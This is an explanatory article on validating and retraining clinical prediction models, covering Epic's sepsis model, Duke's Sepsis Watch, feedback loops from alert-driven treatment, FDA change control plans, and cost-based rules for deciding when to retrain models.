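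The threshold row is the most useful one for anyone installing the model, because local training did not put the scores on a common scale. A hospital like Michigan that copied MetroHealth's threshold of 35 would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, and one like MetroHealth that copied Michigan's 14 would get more false alarms than necessary. Each hospital still has to check its threshold against its own outcomes.

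The last row matters because version 2 gives unreliable scores in the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count yet, and Wong, Currey and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. With a sensitivity of 60% among the remaining 70%, the model would catch about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases in advance. At Emory, where far fewer cases were left out, it would catch about 54%.

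The alert burden also remained high. At the 60% threshold, version 2 would have flagged roughly 50 patients a day at Michigan, about seven of whom later developed sepsis. This counts each patient once. If staff responded to every score above the threshold, they would handle 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the system, for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

On the same patients, version 1 did worse than version 2 at every site and every threshold. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, and its positive predictive value from 0.07 to 0.14. The comparison may slightly overstate version 2's advantage, because clinicians saw only that version's alerts. An alert can lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders count towards classifying the patient as a Sepsis-3 case. Wong, Currey and colleagues recognised this risk but found that sepsis rates had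 stayed in line with earlier years, so the effect was probably small.

### Easier patients and easier definitions

Much of the difference between Michigan's AUROC of 0.63 in 2021 and the 0.82 to 0.92 reported in 2026 comes from the patients included, not from progress. The 2021 study covered patients admitted to hospital, while the later one also included people who visited the emergency department and went home. Most of those people are easy to recognise as not having sepsis, so including them raises the AUROC. At Emory and MetroHealth, half of all encounters lasted about five hours or less.

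Dutta and colleagues found that version 2's AUROC depended heavily on which patients were included. It was 0.89 across all 198,494 encounters, two-thirds of which were emergency visits that ended without admission, but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Clinicians probably need more help with the admitted patients.

The definition matters too. Dutta and colleagues applied three definitions to the same patients and the same scores.

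| Definition | Share of encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, which version 2 learned from | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1, based on the federal measure of hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, for public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, a definition it was not trained on. Its alerts were more often correct under Sepsis-3, because more than twice as many cases meet that definition. A vendor and a critic could each choose a definition in good faith and report results nine points apart.

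### What local training contributed

Local training alone could not have fixed version 1. If Michigan had refitted the old model on its own billing codes, the model would only have become better at predicting how Michigan's doctors treat and bill for sepsis. Fixing that required a new label, which Epic could supply centrally.

The new design seems to have reduced the model's dependence on doctors' orders. Wong, Currey and colleagues repeated their test using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a body fluid culture or lactate (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis). The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. For Sepsis-3, Dutta and colleagues found no drop when they removed scores from after culture or antibiotic orders, but the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they removed scores from after the first lactate order. The model still uses medication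 as an input, so some leakage from treatment may remain.

Local training can adjust the weights to a hospital's own patients and record-keeping. All four systems in the February study had done this and none ran an untuned copy alongside, so it is hard to tell how much it adds. The closest comparison comes from a study by Tuttle and colleagues, who ran the untuned version on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals around Boston. It had an AUROC of 0.86, well inside the range of the tuned models. At a threshold of 25, its sensitivity was 62% and its positive predictive value 14.5%. This suggests that most of the improvement over version 1 came from the redesign, though the Boston study used different patients and a slightly different measure of organ dysfunction.

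Dutta and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.84 for their tuned model when looking eight hours ahead. Over the same window, Tuttle and colleagues' AUROC dropped to 0.62 when they judged individual predictions rather than each patient's highest score. Tuttle and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for each hour after admission and then averaged the results. This removes an easy source of accuracy, since both high scores and sepsis are concentrated in the first hours of a stay. If Dutta and colleagues pooled all hours, as seems likely, much of the gap could come from this difference in method rather than from local training. Running tuned and untuned copies silently on the same patients would be an inexpensive way to settle the question.

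Local training also left large differences in performance between sites. Michigan had the lowest AUROC. Wong, Currey and colleagues attribute the weaker results there and in Oregon to more complex patients and more cases of sepsis that began after admission, which are harder to predict. More retraining won't help much if the remaining errors come from harder cases.

### Sepsis Watch, a model that travelled

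Duke University's Sepsis Watch shows that not every hospital needs its own model. Duke trained the model, a recurrent neural network that processes a patient's measurements in sequence, on data from one hospital between October 2014 and December 2015. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, so the model still ranked patients very well in a different state, about five years after its training data were collected and during a pandemic.

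The study's preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, reports a positive predictive value of 16% to 24% at 60% sensitivity, close to what the locally tuned version 2 achieved elsewhere. It adds that local tuning requires extra expertise, staff and computing that a portable model would not need.

The label is one likely reason for the success. Duke defined sepsis by abnormal vital signs or blood counts, a blood culture order and signs of organ damage. Apart from the culture order, these criteria mean much the same in Ohio as in North Carolina. The test was also easier than some of Epic's. It covered only the first 36 hours for patients who came through an emergency department, so it left out most of the sepsis that develops late in a hospital stay. Nobody ran the Epic model on the same patients. The preprint's alert counts are also hard to use because they are inconsistent. For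 the largest department, at a positive predictive value of 20%, the preprint gives 7 alerts a day in one place and 29 in another.

Sepsis Watch shows that a model can move to new emergency departments without retraining, at least between these two health systems. It is unknown whether it would perform as well on the wards of a large cancer centre.

### Whether the alerts change care

An alert can help only if it reaches a clinician who has not yet acted and who then does something useful. Version 2's alerts fairly often come before the clinician has acted. Among the cases it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first order that suggested a clinician had recognised sepsis. Version 1 was weaker on timing. EHRIntelligence's *Epic Sepsis Prediction Model Lacks Clinical Decision Support Timeliness* describes a comparison in which Version 1 was more accurate than older scoring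 rules at high thresholds but gave later warnings and missed more cases.

Attempts to reduce the number of alerts can make the system worse at identifying sepsis. Many hospitals mute further alerts for a patient after the first one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. Their explanation is that patients who eventually develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm, which then mutes alerts as sepsis approaches. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend muting anyway, because there are otherwise so many alerts, and suggest that nurses or team meetings screen the remaining patients. The staff time for this screening is part of the system's running cost and, unlike retraining, is needed every day.

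There is little evidence that the Epic model helps patients. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that links it to better outcomes, a before-and-after comparison in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after the alerts began. They consider the study highly prone to bias because it used billing codes to find cases and the hospital was paying more attention to sepsis at the time.

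A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a hospital records 100 sepsis cases a year and 20 of those patients die. After the alerts start, staff also recognise and code 50 milder cases, and one of those patients dies. There are now 21 deaths among 150 patients, so the odds of dying have fallen by about 35%, although the alerts have not saved anyone. A real benefit could produce the same figures. The two large studies of tuned version 2 also cannot show whether the model reduces deaths, because Wong, Currey and colleagues did not measure its effect on outcomes and the clinicians at Mass General Brigham never saw the scores.

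## Retraining medical models: altered data and approval of changes

If sepsis alerts save lives, they also change the records that hospitals later use to retrain the model. A patient who would have died without an alert enters the database as a survivor with the same abnormal blood tests. Because of this feedback effect, retraining on the newest records can make a useful model harmful. Even a good update takes time and money, because the maker has to validate it and may need a regulator's permission to release it.

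### How a model unlearns a risk

In a hypothetical group of patients with similar test results, 40% will deteriorate if nobody intervenes. A hospital trains a model on records from before it had any alerts, so the model estimates their risk at 40%, above the alert threshold of 30%. Staff treat these patients, which halves their risk to 20%.

A year later, the hospital retrains the model on that year's records. Only 20% of the group deteriorated, so the new model estimates their risk at 20% and gives no alert. Staff stop treating them and the risk returns to 40%.

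| Year | Model's estimate | Alert at 30%? | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | No | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 20% |

Without alerts, 200 more of every 1,000 such patients deteriorate in a year. Ordinary validation would not prevent this. When the team tests the retrained model on held-out records from year 1, its predicted risk of 20% matches the recorded rate, so it looks perfectly calibrated. The old model appears to overstate the risk twofold. A team that accepts whichever version scores better would therefore replace the safe model with the harmful one. Recalibration would fail in the same way because it relies on the same outcomes.

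The estimate of 20% is correct for patients who get an alert and treatment. But staff deciding whether to treat someone need to know the risk without treatment, which the new records don't contain.

The example is extreme because every alert leads to treatment and nobody is treated without one. In practice, doctors ignore some alerts and spot some patients on their own, so the records change less. The effect is also weak if the alerts rarely change patients' outcomes, which may be true of some sepsis alerts, so the models most exposed to it are those whose alerts improve outcomes.

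### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank may charge a borrower more interest because its model predicts a default, which makes the default more likely. The theory also covers people who change their own data to get a better result from a model. A similar problem arises when home sellers accept only the offers that a pricing model has set too high.

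Standard theory assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters θ. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) is the penalty for that model's error on a case Z. Repeated retraining then follows this rule:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases from D(θ(t))

Each new model is the best one for the data its predecessor produced. A model is performatively stable if it is the best one for the data it produces itself, so retraining returns the same model. No estimate is stable in the hospital example above, because an estimate of 30% or more leads to 20% and a lower one leads to 40%. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

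They prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. It is an upper limit on how far the distribution moves for each unit of change in the parameters, measured by the earth mover's distance (roughly, how much probability has to move and how far).
- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change. If β is large, a small change in the data may shift the best parameters a long way.
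- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, meaning its minimum curvature. If γ is large, the loss rises steeply on both sides of the best parameters, which holds them in place when the data change.

Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks whenever this ratio is below 1.

Suppose the hospital drops the threshold and staff treat patients with higher estimated risk more intensively, so that the share who deteriorate is 40% minus half the estimate. Then ε is 0.5 and, if the model minimises squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition holds. Successive models estimate the risk at 40%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and the estimates settle at 26.7%. If the effect of treatment were twice as strong, so that the share was 40% minus the whole estimate, ε would be 1 and the condition would fail. The estimates would then alternate between 40%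 and 0%.

A hard threshold is even worse, because moving the estimate from 29.9% to 30% changes the share who deteriorate by 20 points, and no finite ε can describe that jump. Real patients' scores are spread out, however, so a small change in the weights moves only a few patients across the threshold. This should make the overall response smoother, but a hospital would have to measure whether it is smooth enough.

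Convergence also doesn't make a model safe to use. The stable estimate of 26.7% correctly predicts the risk under current treatment, but users can't tell from the model's output that the untreated risk is 40%.

The stable model is less accurate than the performative optimum, which Perdomo and colleagues define as the model with the smallest average loss on the data it produces. In the gradual version of the hospital example, the optimum is an estimate of 32.5%, although only about 24% of patients would then deteriorate. Exaggerating the risk reduces the loss because it leads to more treatment, which makes deterioration rarer and therefore easier to predict. Here that is also good for patients, but in a group of borrowers who default more than half the time, minimising loss would mean pushing even more of them into default. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable point and the optimum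 are close together when ε is small, so this is mainly a concern where predictions strongly affect outcomes.

The theory is a limited guide for hospitals. It assumes that the same model always produces the same data, so it does not account for epidemics, new treatments or nurses who grow tired of alerts. With a finite number of records, the guarantee for full retraining also requires ε to be below half of γ/β, and the number of records needed grows exponentially with the number of variables.

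*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that reusing data from earlier rounds of retraining leads to a stable point in more cases. In the example that alternates between 40% and 0%, for instance, if the hospital pools equal numbers of records from the two kinds of year, the model estimates 20%, and that estimate produces a real rate of 20%. Pooling cannot help in the hard-threshold example, because it has no stable point.

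### Simulated losses in intensive care

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, estimated the size of the problem using records of 130,000 intensive care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days after admission, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). They simulated using these models, varying how often clinicians followed the predictions and how well the treatment worked, and compared specificity at a fixed sensitivity of 90%.

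| Scenario | Loss |
|---|---|
| Hospital uses a mortality model, then retrains it once | 9% to 39% of specificity |
| Hospital uses a kidney injury model, then builds its first mortality model | 8% to 15% of the mortality model's specificity |
| Hospital uses both models at the same time | 1% to 28% of each model's effective accuracy |

Specificity falls because patients who were saved look like patients who died. To keep catching 90% of deaths, the retrained model has to flag more survivors. If specificity fell from 70% to 50%, for example, a unit with 1,000 survivors would have 500 false alarms instead of 300.

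The second scenario is the most worrying for an organisation with many single-task models. The mortality model was new, so no earlier version of it could have affected its training data, but another model had already altered that data. A hospital with 30 models has 435 pairs that might interfere with each other, and the team behind one model may not know that another exists. Tuning Epic's sepsis model locally on records from a period with live alerts carries the same risk.

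These figures come from a simulation, and their ranges are wide because they depend heavily on its assumptions. Vaid and colleagues point out that hospitals rarely know in advance how well a recommended treatment will work or how often staff will follow the advice. They tested only yes-or-no predictions from tabular data. The study is convincing about the mechanism, but a hospital can't use it to predict how much its own model would degrade.

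Feedback also distorts the measured performance of a model that nobody has retrained. Suppose 100 patients would die without treatment, the model flags 60 of them, and treatment saves 30 of those 60. The records then show 70 deaths, of which the model flagged 30, so its sensitivity appears to be 43% when it was really 60%. More effective treatment would lower the measured sensitivity further. A hospital that retrains whenever measured performance drops could therefore retrain a model because treating the patients it flagged saved lives.

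### Ways to recover the untreated risk

Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every scenario, and they suggest that hospitals may have to record when they use a model. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid calls for health systems to track every patient affected by a prediction.

A useful log would contain the score, whether staff saw an alert, and what they did next. The hospital could then include treatment as an input and use the retrained model to estimate each patient's risk without it. This works only if some similar patients went untreated. The estimates can still be misleading because doctors tend to treat the patients who look sickest, often for reasons they don't record, so treatment may appear to increase the risk.

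Leaving treated patients out of the training data is simpler but removes most of the high-risk cases, the ones most needed for training. Logging takes fairly little computing. The organisational work is harder, because every team has to share its log with every other team, including those that will build models years later.

Withholding alerts for a random sample of patients would give cleaner data but harm some of them. If a hospital did this for 100 patients with a 40% untreated risk, about 40 would deteriorate instead of 20, and the resulting risk estimate would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 50%. The actual harm would probably be smaller, because doctors could still recognise and treat some of these patients without an alert, but then the data would no longer measure the untreated risk.

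Withholding an alert that is known to save lives is hard to defend if the only purpose is to keep a model's training data clean. Withholding alerts is much easier to justify when nobody knows whether they help, as with many sepsis models. A randomised trial would then show whether alerts should be used at all, which is the more important question, and would also provide unaltered training data. The trial would still need ethical review and a rule for stopping early if the patients without alerts did clearly worse.

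Two milder options are to introduce alerts ward by ward, and to withhold them only for patients whose risk is just above the threshold, where the benefit of treatment is least certain. The second provides little information about patients at higher risk. A hospital can also run a new model silently before switching on its alerts and keep the records from that period for later tests, but those records become less representative every year. Hospitals therefore have to weigh the benefit of using data unaffected by alerts against the benefit of using recent data.

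### Evidence from Toronto that retraining can help

Hospitals may still have good reason to retrain their models. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, tested retraining on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to August 2020. Their neural network predicted each day whether a patient on a general medical ward would die in hospital within two weeks.

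The researchers built a detector that compares the model's recent outputs with its outputs on the original data. It doesn't require data on which patients died, so it can raise an alarm before outcomes are recorded. It found differences between academic and community hospitals, and changes in how often one hospital ordered two common blood tests. These shifts harmed the model's performance, with the AUROC falling by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. A switch to a more sensitive heart test at two hospitals caused no detectable shift.

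Subasri and colleagues then simulated daily monitoring from March 2019 to August 2020, a period that included the first wave of COVID-19. Updating the model when the detector found a shift worked better than updating it on a fixed schedule, and better than leaving it unchanged during the pandemic. The best version updated every 120 days, using the most recent 60 days of data. Training on longer periods made the results worse.

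The size of the benefit is unclear. Subasri and colleagues report an AUROC gain of 0.44 over the unchanged model. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model would have scored 0.56 or below, close to chance. That is hard to believe, because it scored between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main groups of diagnoses. The figure may be a misprint or use a different scale. The researchers also appear to have chosen the best settings using the same 18 months of data on which they reported the result, which would make the gain look larger than a hospital could expect.

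The Toronto results don't contradict the simulation by Vaid and colleagues, because the model was never in use at these hospitals and its predictions could not have changed anyone's treatment. Retraining helped because the data had changed for other reasons. If alerts had changed the outcomes of patients whose inputs stayed the same, this detector would have missed the change, because a fixed model gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Subasri and colleagues themselves list feedback loops among the risks of continual updating.

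A hospital therefore needs to know why its data have changed before it retrains a model. New laboratory equipment or a different mix of patients is usually a good reason to retrain, but a falling death rate among flagged patients may be a reason not to.

### What a US maker can change without asking again

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that legally counts as a medical device. Its process is designed for devices that stay largely the same after approval, and a significant change generally requires a new submission, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. The developer of a model that needs regular retraining might therefore have to repeat the process for every significant update.

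A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get permission for future changes in advance. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, and FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what they should contain. (FDA issued a new version in August 2025.) A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often the maker expects to make it, whether software or people will carry it out, and whether it will apply everywhere or differ between hospitals.
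- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the results that the new version must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will limit the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan with the device. After that, the maker can release any update that the plan describes if it follows the protocol and the update passes the tests. Suitable changes include retraining on new data from the same kind of patients, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving performance for a particular group of patients. A plan cannot change the device's intended use. The maker usually needs to file a new submission to change the plan or to make a significant update that departs from it.

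The plan removes a wait for the regulator but not the cost of validation. The FDA expects the test data to be independent of the training data and generally to come from other sites, so a hospital's own recent records may not be enough. Someone also has to establish the correct answer for each test case.

Fibresolve, software that analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, shows how expensive that can be. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan under which its maker, IMVARIA, updated it. The test set had only 300 patients, but 284 of them had tissue from surgery to support the diagnosis. IMVARIA had to show that the new version met the original targets for sensitivity and specificity and was no more than 10 percentage points worse than the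 old one on either.

The update passed, with a sensitivity of 44.6% against 41.0% and a specificity of 88.0% against 86.6%. This amounts to three more correct diagnoses of the disease and three fewer false ones, differences small enough to be chance. IMVARIA added age, sex and lung capacity as inputs but used the same training patients as before, so the update wasn't retraining in the usual sense.

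The test patients came from records collected between 2005 and 2018. Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how well either works on patients today. Old records are still useful for testing a model with alerts. If the hospital in the first example had kept a test set from before its alerts began, the team would have seen the retrained model predict 20% for a group in which 40% deteriorated. A protocol for such a model should probably require both old and recent test data.

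Regulators leave most decisions about when to update a medical model to its maker. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) note in *AEGIS* that neither US nor EU rules specify which measures or limits should trigger an update. They built software that sorts each retrained model into one of four categories: approve, approve with conditions, send to clinicians for review, or reject. In one test, they contaminated a sepsis model's training data with records from another hospital. Sensitivity fell from the reference version's 0.723 to 0.702, exceeding the permitted drop of 0.015, so the software sent the update for review. The limits were illustrative, and a real maker would have to justify its own.

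### Few devices have a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found that only 43 of the 794 AI devices FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan. Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers to adoption remain unidentified. Eglovitch (2026) summarised the findings in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

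*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher share for 2024 alone, with plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). If those 168 devices are among the 794, the other 626 would need to have just 15 plans between them for the two counts to agree. That seems unlikely, so the researchers probably used different definitions or sources, but in both counts most devices have no plan.

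One reason may be that makers are under little pressure to retrain. Afdideh and colleagues point out that the FDA's database of adverse events does not capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because it isn't a reportable event. A maker that leaves its model alone avoids the cost of validation, and the decline may never appear in any official record. Some makers may also be unable to say years in advance which changes they will need.

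### Planned changes under EU law

The EU AI Act has a similar but less detailed provision. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment (the check that it meets the legal requirements) after a substantial modification. Under Article 43(4), a change does not count as substantial if the provider defined it in advance and documented it at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law does not specify how precisely the provider must describe the change.

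Medical devices also remain subject to the EU's separate device rules, and Afdideh and colleagues found no EU equivalent of the FDA plan as of October 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) describes a political agreement from May 2026 under which the AI Act's high-risk obligations will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028.

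## Deciding when to retrain: a payments company's method

An organisation that is free to retrain a model and trusts its new data still has to decide how often to retrain. Researchers at Block, which owns the payments app Cash App, helped develop a method for deciding when to do it. The method is easier to judge after working through a simpler rule that needs only two numbers.

### A square-root rule

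Suppose each retraining costs c. The staleness cost of keeping the old model starts at zero and grows by g every week. After t weeks the model loses gt a week, so over an interval of T weeks it loses gT²/2 in total, or gT/2 a week on average. Retraining adds c/T a week:

average weekly cost = c/T + gT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + g/2, is zero:

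T = √(2c/g)

For example, a company might make 100,000 automated decisions a week and lose $5 on each error. If its model's error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a week compared with a new model's, each week since retraining adds 100 errors to the weekly total, so g is $500. If one retraining costs $20,000 including validation, the best interval is √80, or about nine weeks.

| Interval | Retraining, per week | Staleness, per week | Total, per week |
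|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $20,000 | $250 | $20,250 |
| 4 weeks | $5,000 | $1,000 | $6,000 |
| 9 weeks | $2,200 | $2,250 | about $4,500 |
| 18 weeks | $1,100 | $4,500 | $5,600 |
| 52 weeks | $400 | $13,000 | $13,400 |

The total cost changes slowly near the minimum. Retraining at half or twice the best interval costs only 25% more. Because the formula for the interval takes a square root, the estimate of g would have to be wrong by a factor of four to cause an error that large. A company that retrains every quarter because that suits its calendar would pay about 7% more than the minimum.

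The price of a retraining matters a lot, though. If automation cut it from $20,000 to $200, the best interval would fall to about six days, and some advertising companies retrain within the day. (The price here covers one update, not the cost of the whole system over its lifetime.)

*Fresh Enough to Decide* (2026), on updating models across networked devices, derives a similar square-root formula for how much change to tolerate before an update. Under this formula, updates are more frequent when conditions change quickly.

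### When the rule fails

The rule assumes a steady decline, so it handles sudden shifts badly. Suppose that one week after a scheduled retraining, the company's error rate jumps by one percentage point. That costs $5,000 a week, or $40,000 over the eight weeks until the next retraining. Retraining immediately would cost half as much, and would be worthwhile if the jump is real and there are enough new examples to learn from.

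For the first condition, *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) recommends retraining if the probability of a shift exceeds the cost of an unnecessary retraining divided by the cost of missing a real shift. Here that ratio is $20,000 / $40,000, or 0.5, so the company should retrain if it thinks a shift is more likely than not. With only one week left before the scheduled retraining, missing the shift would cost $5,000, so waiting would be better even if the company were certain that a shift had occurred.

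If labels arrive eight weeks late, every new model is trained on data that are at least eight weeks old. In the example, this delay adds $4,000 a week whatever the retraining interval, so the best interval is still nine weeks. But the delay accounts for almost half of the total cost, and getting labels sooner could save far more than any change to the schedule.

The rule can fail on seasonal data because g can be negative while a model recovers without retraining, as some models did in the ageing experiment. Retraining every nine weeks on a short window of data could also produce a model fitted to a season that has just ended.

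The company also has to measure g against a new model, since the deployed model's error rate may be rising only because the task has become harder. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) proposes keeping a shadow copy that continues to learn and tracking how far the two diverge. This is worthwhile if most of the cost of retraining comes from validation and deployment, which the shadow copy doesn't need. It saves little if most of the cost comes from labels or computing.

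### Forecasting the errors of models that don't exist yet

Regol and colleagues presented their method at the ICML machine learning conference in 2025. Three of the five researchers worked on Cash App's risk team, whose models must detect people who change their behaviour to avoid being caught. The method does not assume that a model's performance declines steadily, which would be a poor assumption for such models.

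The method divides time into periods. At each one, the company either retrains or keeps the current model, and the total cost of a schedule is

C = c × (number of retrainings) + e × N × (sum of the error rates in all periods)

where e is the cost of an error and N is the number of predictions per period. The sum includes errors that even a new model would make, but these are the same under every schedule, so any difference in the second term comes from staleness.

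Dividing everything by eN leaves a single setting, the cost ratio α = c/(eN), which is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. For the company above, eN is $500,000 and α is 0.04, so a retraining costs as much as four extra percentage points of error for one week. In their post for Cash App, Regol and colleagues describe α as the dollar value of one percentage point of accuracy, which is closer to the inverse, so the formula is the better guide for applying the method.

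Regol and colleagues forecast the unknown future error rates, including those of models that nobody has trained yet, with a linear regression on past results. In the main tests, it started with only 21 scores, each showing how one past model did on one past dataset. The regression uses the training date, the test date, the gap between them, and how far the average inputs moved between the two latest datasets. Each forecast is a probability distribution, and they refit the regression as new scores arrive.

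The method then calculates the distribution of total cost up to the end of the planning horizon for retraining now and for keeping the model. It chooses the option with the lower 95th percentile. For example, if keeping the model would probably cost $190,000 but could plausibly cost $300,000, while retraining would probably cost $200,000 and could plausibly cost $230,000, the method recommends retraining. This cautious rule did better than comparing medians on five of six datasets, mostly by small margins.

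### Results on seven datasets

Five of the datasets were real: electricity prices in New South Wales, flight delays, suspicious Yelp reviews, reviews of video games, and wildlife photographs. The other two were artificial, one with covariate shift and one with concept shift. Each test covered eight periods. Regol and colleagues tried ten values of α on each dataset, from zero to the value at which retraining was never worthwhile, and combined the resulting costs into one score.

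Their method had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets. An earlier method called CARA did slightly better on flight delays, despite the abstract's claim that the new method consistently outperforms the others. The new method's margin over the next best was 18% for the wildlife photographs (based on only three trials), 8% for the artificial concept shift, 5% for electricity and below half a percent for the other three datasets where it won.

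A fixed retraining interval tuned on past data is probably the fairest comparison for a company that would otherwise use the square-root rule. Compared with that interval, the new method cut the combined cost by 2% to 19%, depending on the dataset.

The electricity results show what the method does at different prices.

| | α = 0.9: retrainings | α = 0.9: cost | α = 0.1: retrainings | α = 0.1: cost |
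|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best schedule in hindsight | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |
| Regol and colleagues | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| CARA, threshold version | 0 | 2.78 | 0.33 | 2.73 |
| ADWIN, a drift detector (5% setting) | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |

When the retraining cost was low, the new method retrained more often than the others but less than half as often as the best schedule. When it was high, neither CARA nor the best schedule retrained, yet their costs differed by 0.10. Two schedules that never retrain should have the same cost on the same data, so the researchers probably averaged over different trials. The new method's cost was only 0.09 lower than CARA's at that setting. That difference is smaller than the one between two identical schedules, so it doesn't mean much.

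The method did worst on the video game reviews, where model performance followed a less regular pattern. At low values of α, it retrained about as often as it should have but at the wrong times, and methods that retrained more often did better. On the same dataset, though, the cost rose by more than 1% only when the estimate of α was far off. This tolerance is useful because few companies know what an error costs them.

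### A loose limit on the number of retrainings

Regol and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the number of retrainings in the best schedule:

number of retrainings ≤ T − √(α/L)

Here T is the number of periods in the planning horizon, and L is the largest difference in error rate, on the same data, between models trained one period apart. The proof bounds how much one more retraining could save after r earlier ones. The new model is trained at most T − r periods later than the one it replaces, and each of those periods lowers the error rate by at most L. The company can use the new model for at most T − r periods, so the saving is at most L(T − r)². Once this falls below α, another retraining would cost more than it saves.

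For the company above, L is 0.001 and √(α/L) is about 6.3, so the limit for a year is 52 − 6.3, or about 45 retrainings. This rules out little except retraining every week, and it is far above the best number, which is five if the year starts with a new model.

One reason is that the proof assumes the new model can be both as fresh as possible and in use for as long as possible, even though waiting longer to retrain leaves less time to use the new model. Correcting for this lowers the limit only to about 40, because the proof also allows all the earlier retrainings to happen in consecutive weeks at the start. The best schedule divides the year into intervals of roughly √(α/L), up to a factor of √2, while the limit subtracts that quantity just once.

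The limit is more useful over short horizons, where it rules out retraining a model that the company will retire within seven weeks. Under steady decline the true cut-off is almost 13 weeks, because a single retraining halfway through saves gT²/4, which has to exceed $20,000.

### Drift detectors as triggers

A drift detector raises an alarm when incoming data or a model's errors change by more than chance would explain. ADWIN, one of the best known, keeps a window of recent values and signals a change when the averages of two parts of the window differ too much. Many teams retrain whenever the alarm goes off. The alarm doesn't depend on whether retraining costs $200 or $200,000, which is why ADWIN triggered one retraining on average at both prices in the electricity test.

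False alarms can also use up the limited number of retrainings. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared a fixed schedule with two triggers, an error threshold and ADWIN, in 3,933 runs. Each run had a cap of 5 to 20 retrainings and a delay before each new model went live. For models that stayed unchanged between retrainings, the fixed schedule did best under both sudden and gradual shifts. On artificial data, its accuracy was 8.6 to 16 percentage points higher. The triggers did better only when conditions switched back and forth.

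The schedule did better than the error threshold after a sudden shift because random noise had already triggered enough threshold-based retraining to use up most of that policy's budget, while the schedule always had about half left. A company without a strict cap would pay for the false alarms but could still retrain when it needed to, so the schedule's advantage would probably be smaller. In the runs where the model also learned from every new example as it arrived, no policy beat never retraining by a meaningful margin. That result applies to a simple linear model with immediate labels, which few payments companies have.

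Dasari also tried to include a set of card transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. ADWIN used its entire budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial configurations. Dasari then dropped the dataset because its inputs had shifted without consistently harming the model. This may be the study's most relevant result for a payments company, because a detector can correctly flag a change in the data that is not a good reason to retrain.

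Other studies report better results for triggers. Katalay, Dimandja and Masakuna (2025), in *A Multi-Criteria Automated MLOps Pipeline for Cost-Effective Cloud-Based Classifier Retraining*, combined six measures of change into one score and retrained the model when the score passed a threshold. They matched the 75% accuracy of a fixed schedule with an average of 1.4 retrainings instead of 3, and cut the cloud cost by a third. A less frequent fixed schedule might have saved as much, but they didn't test one.

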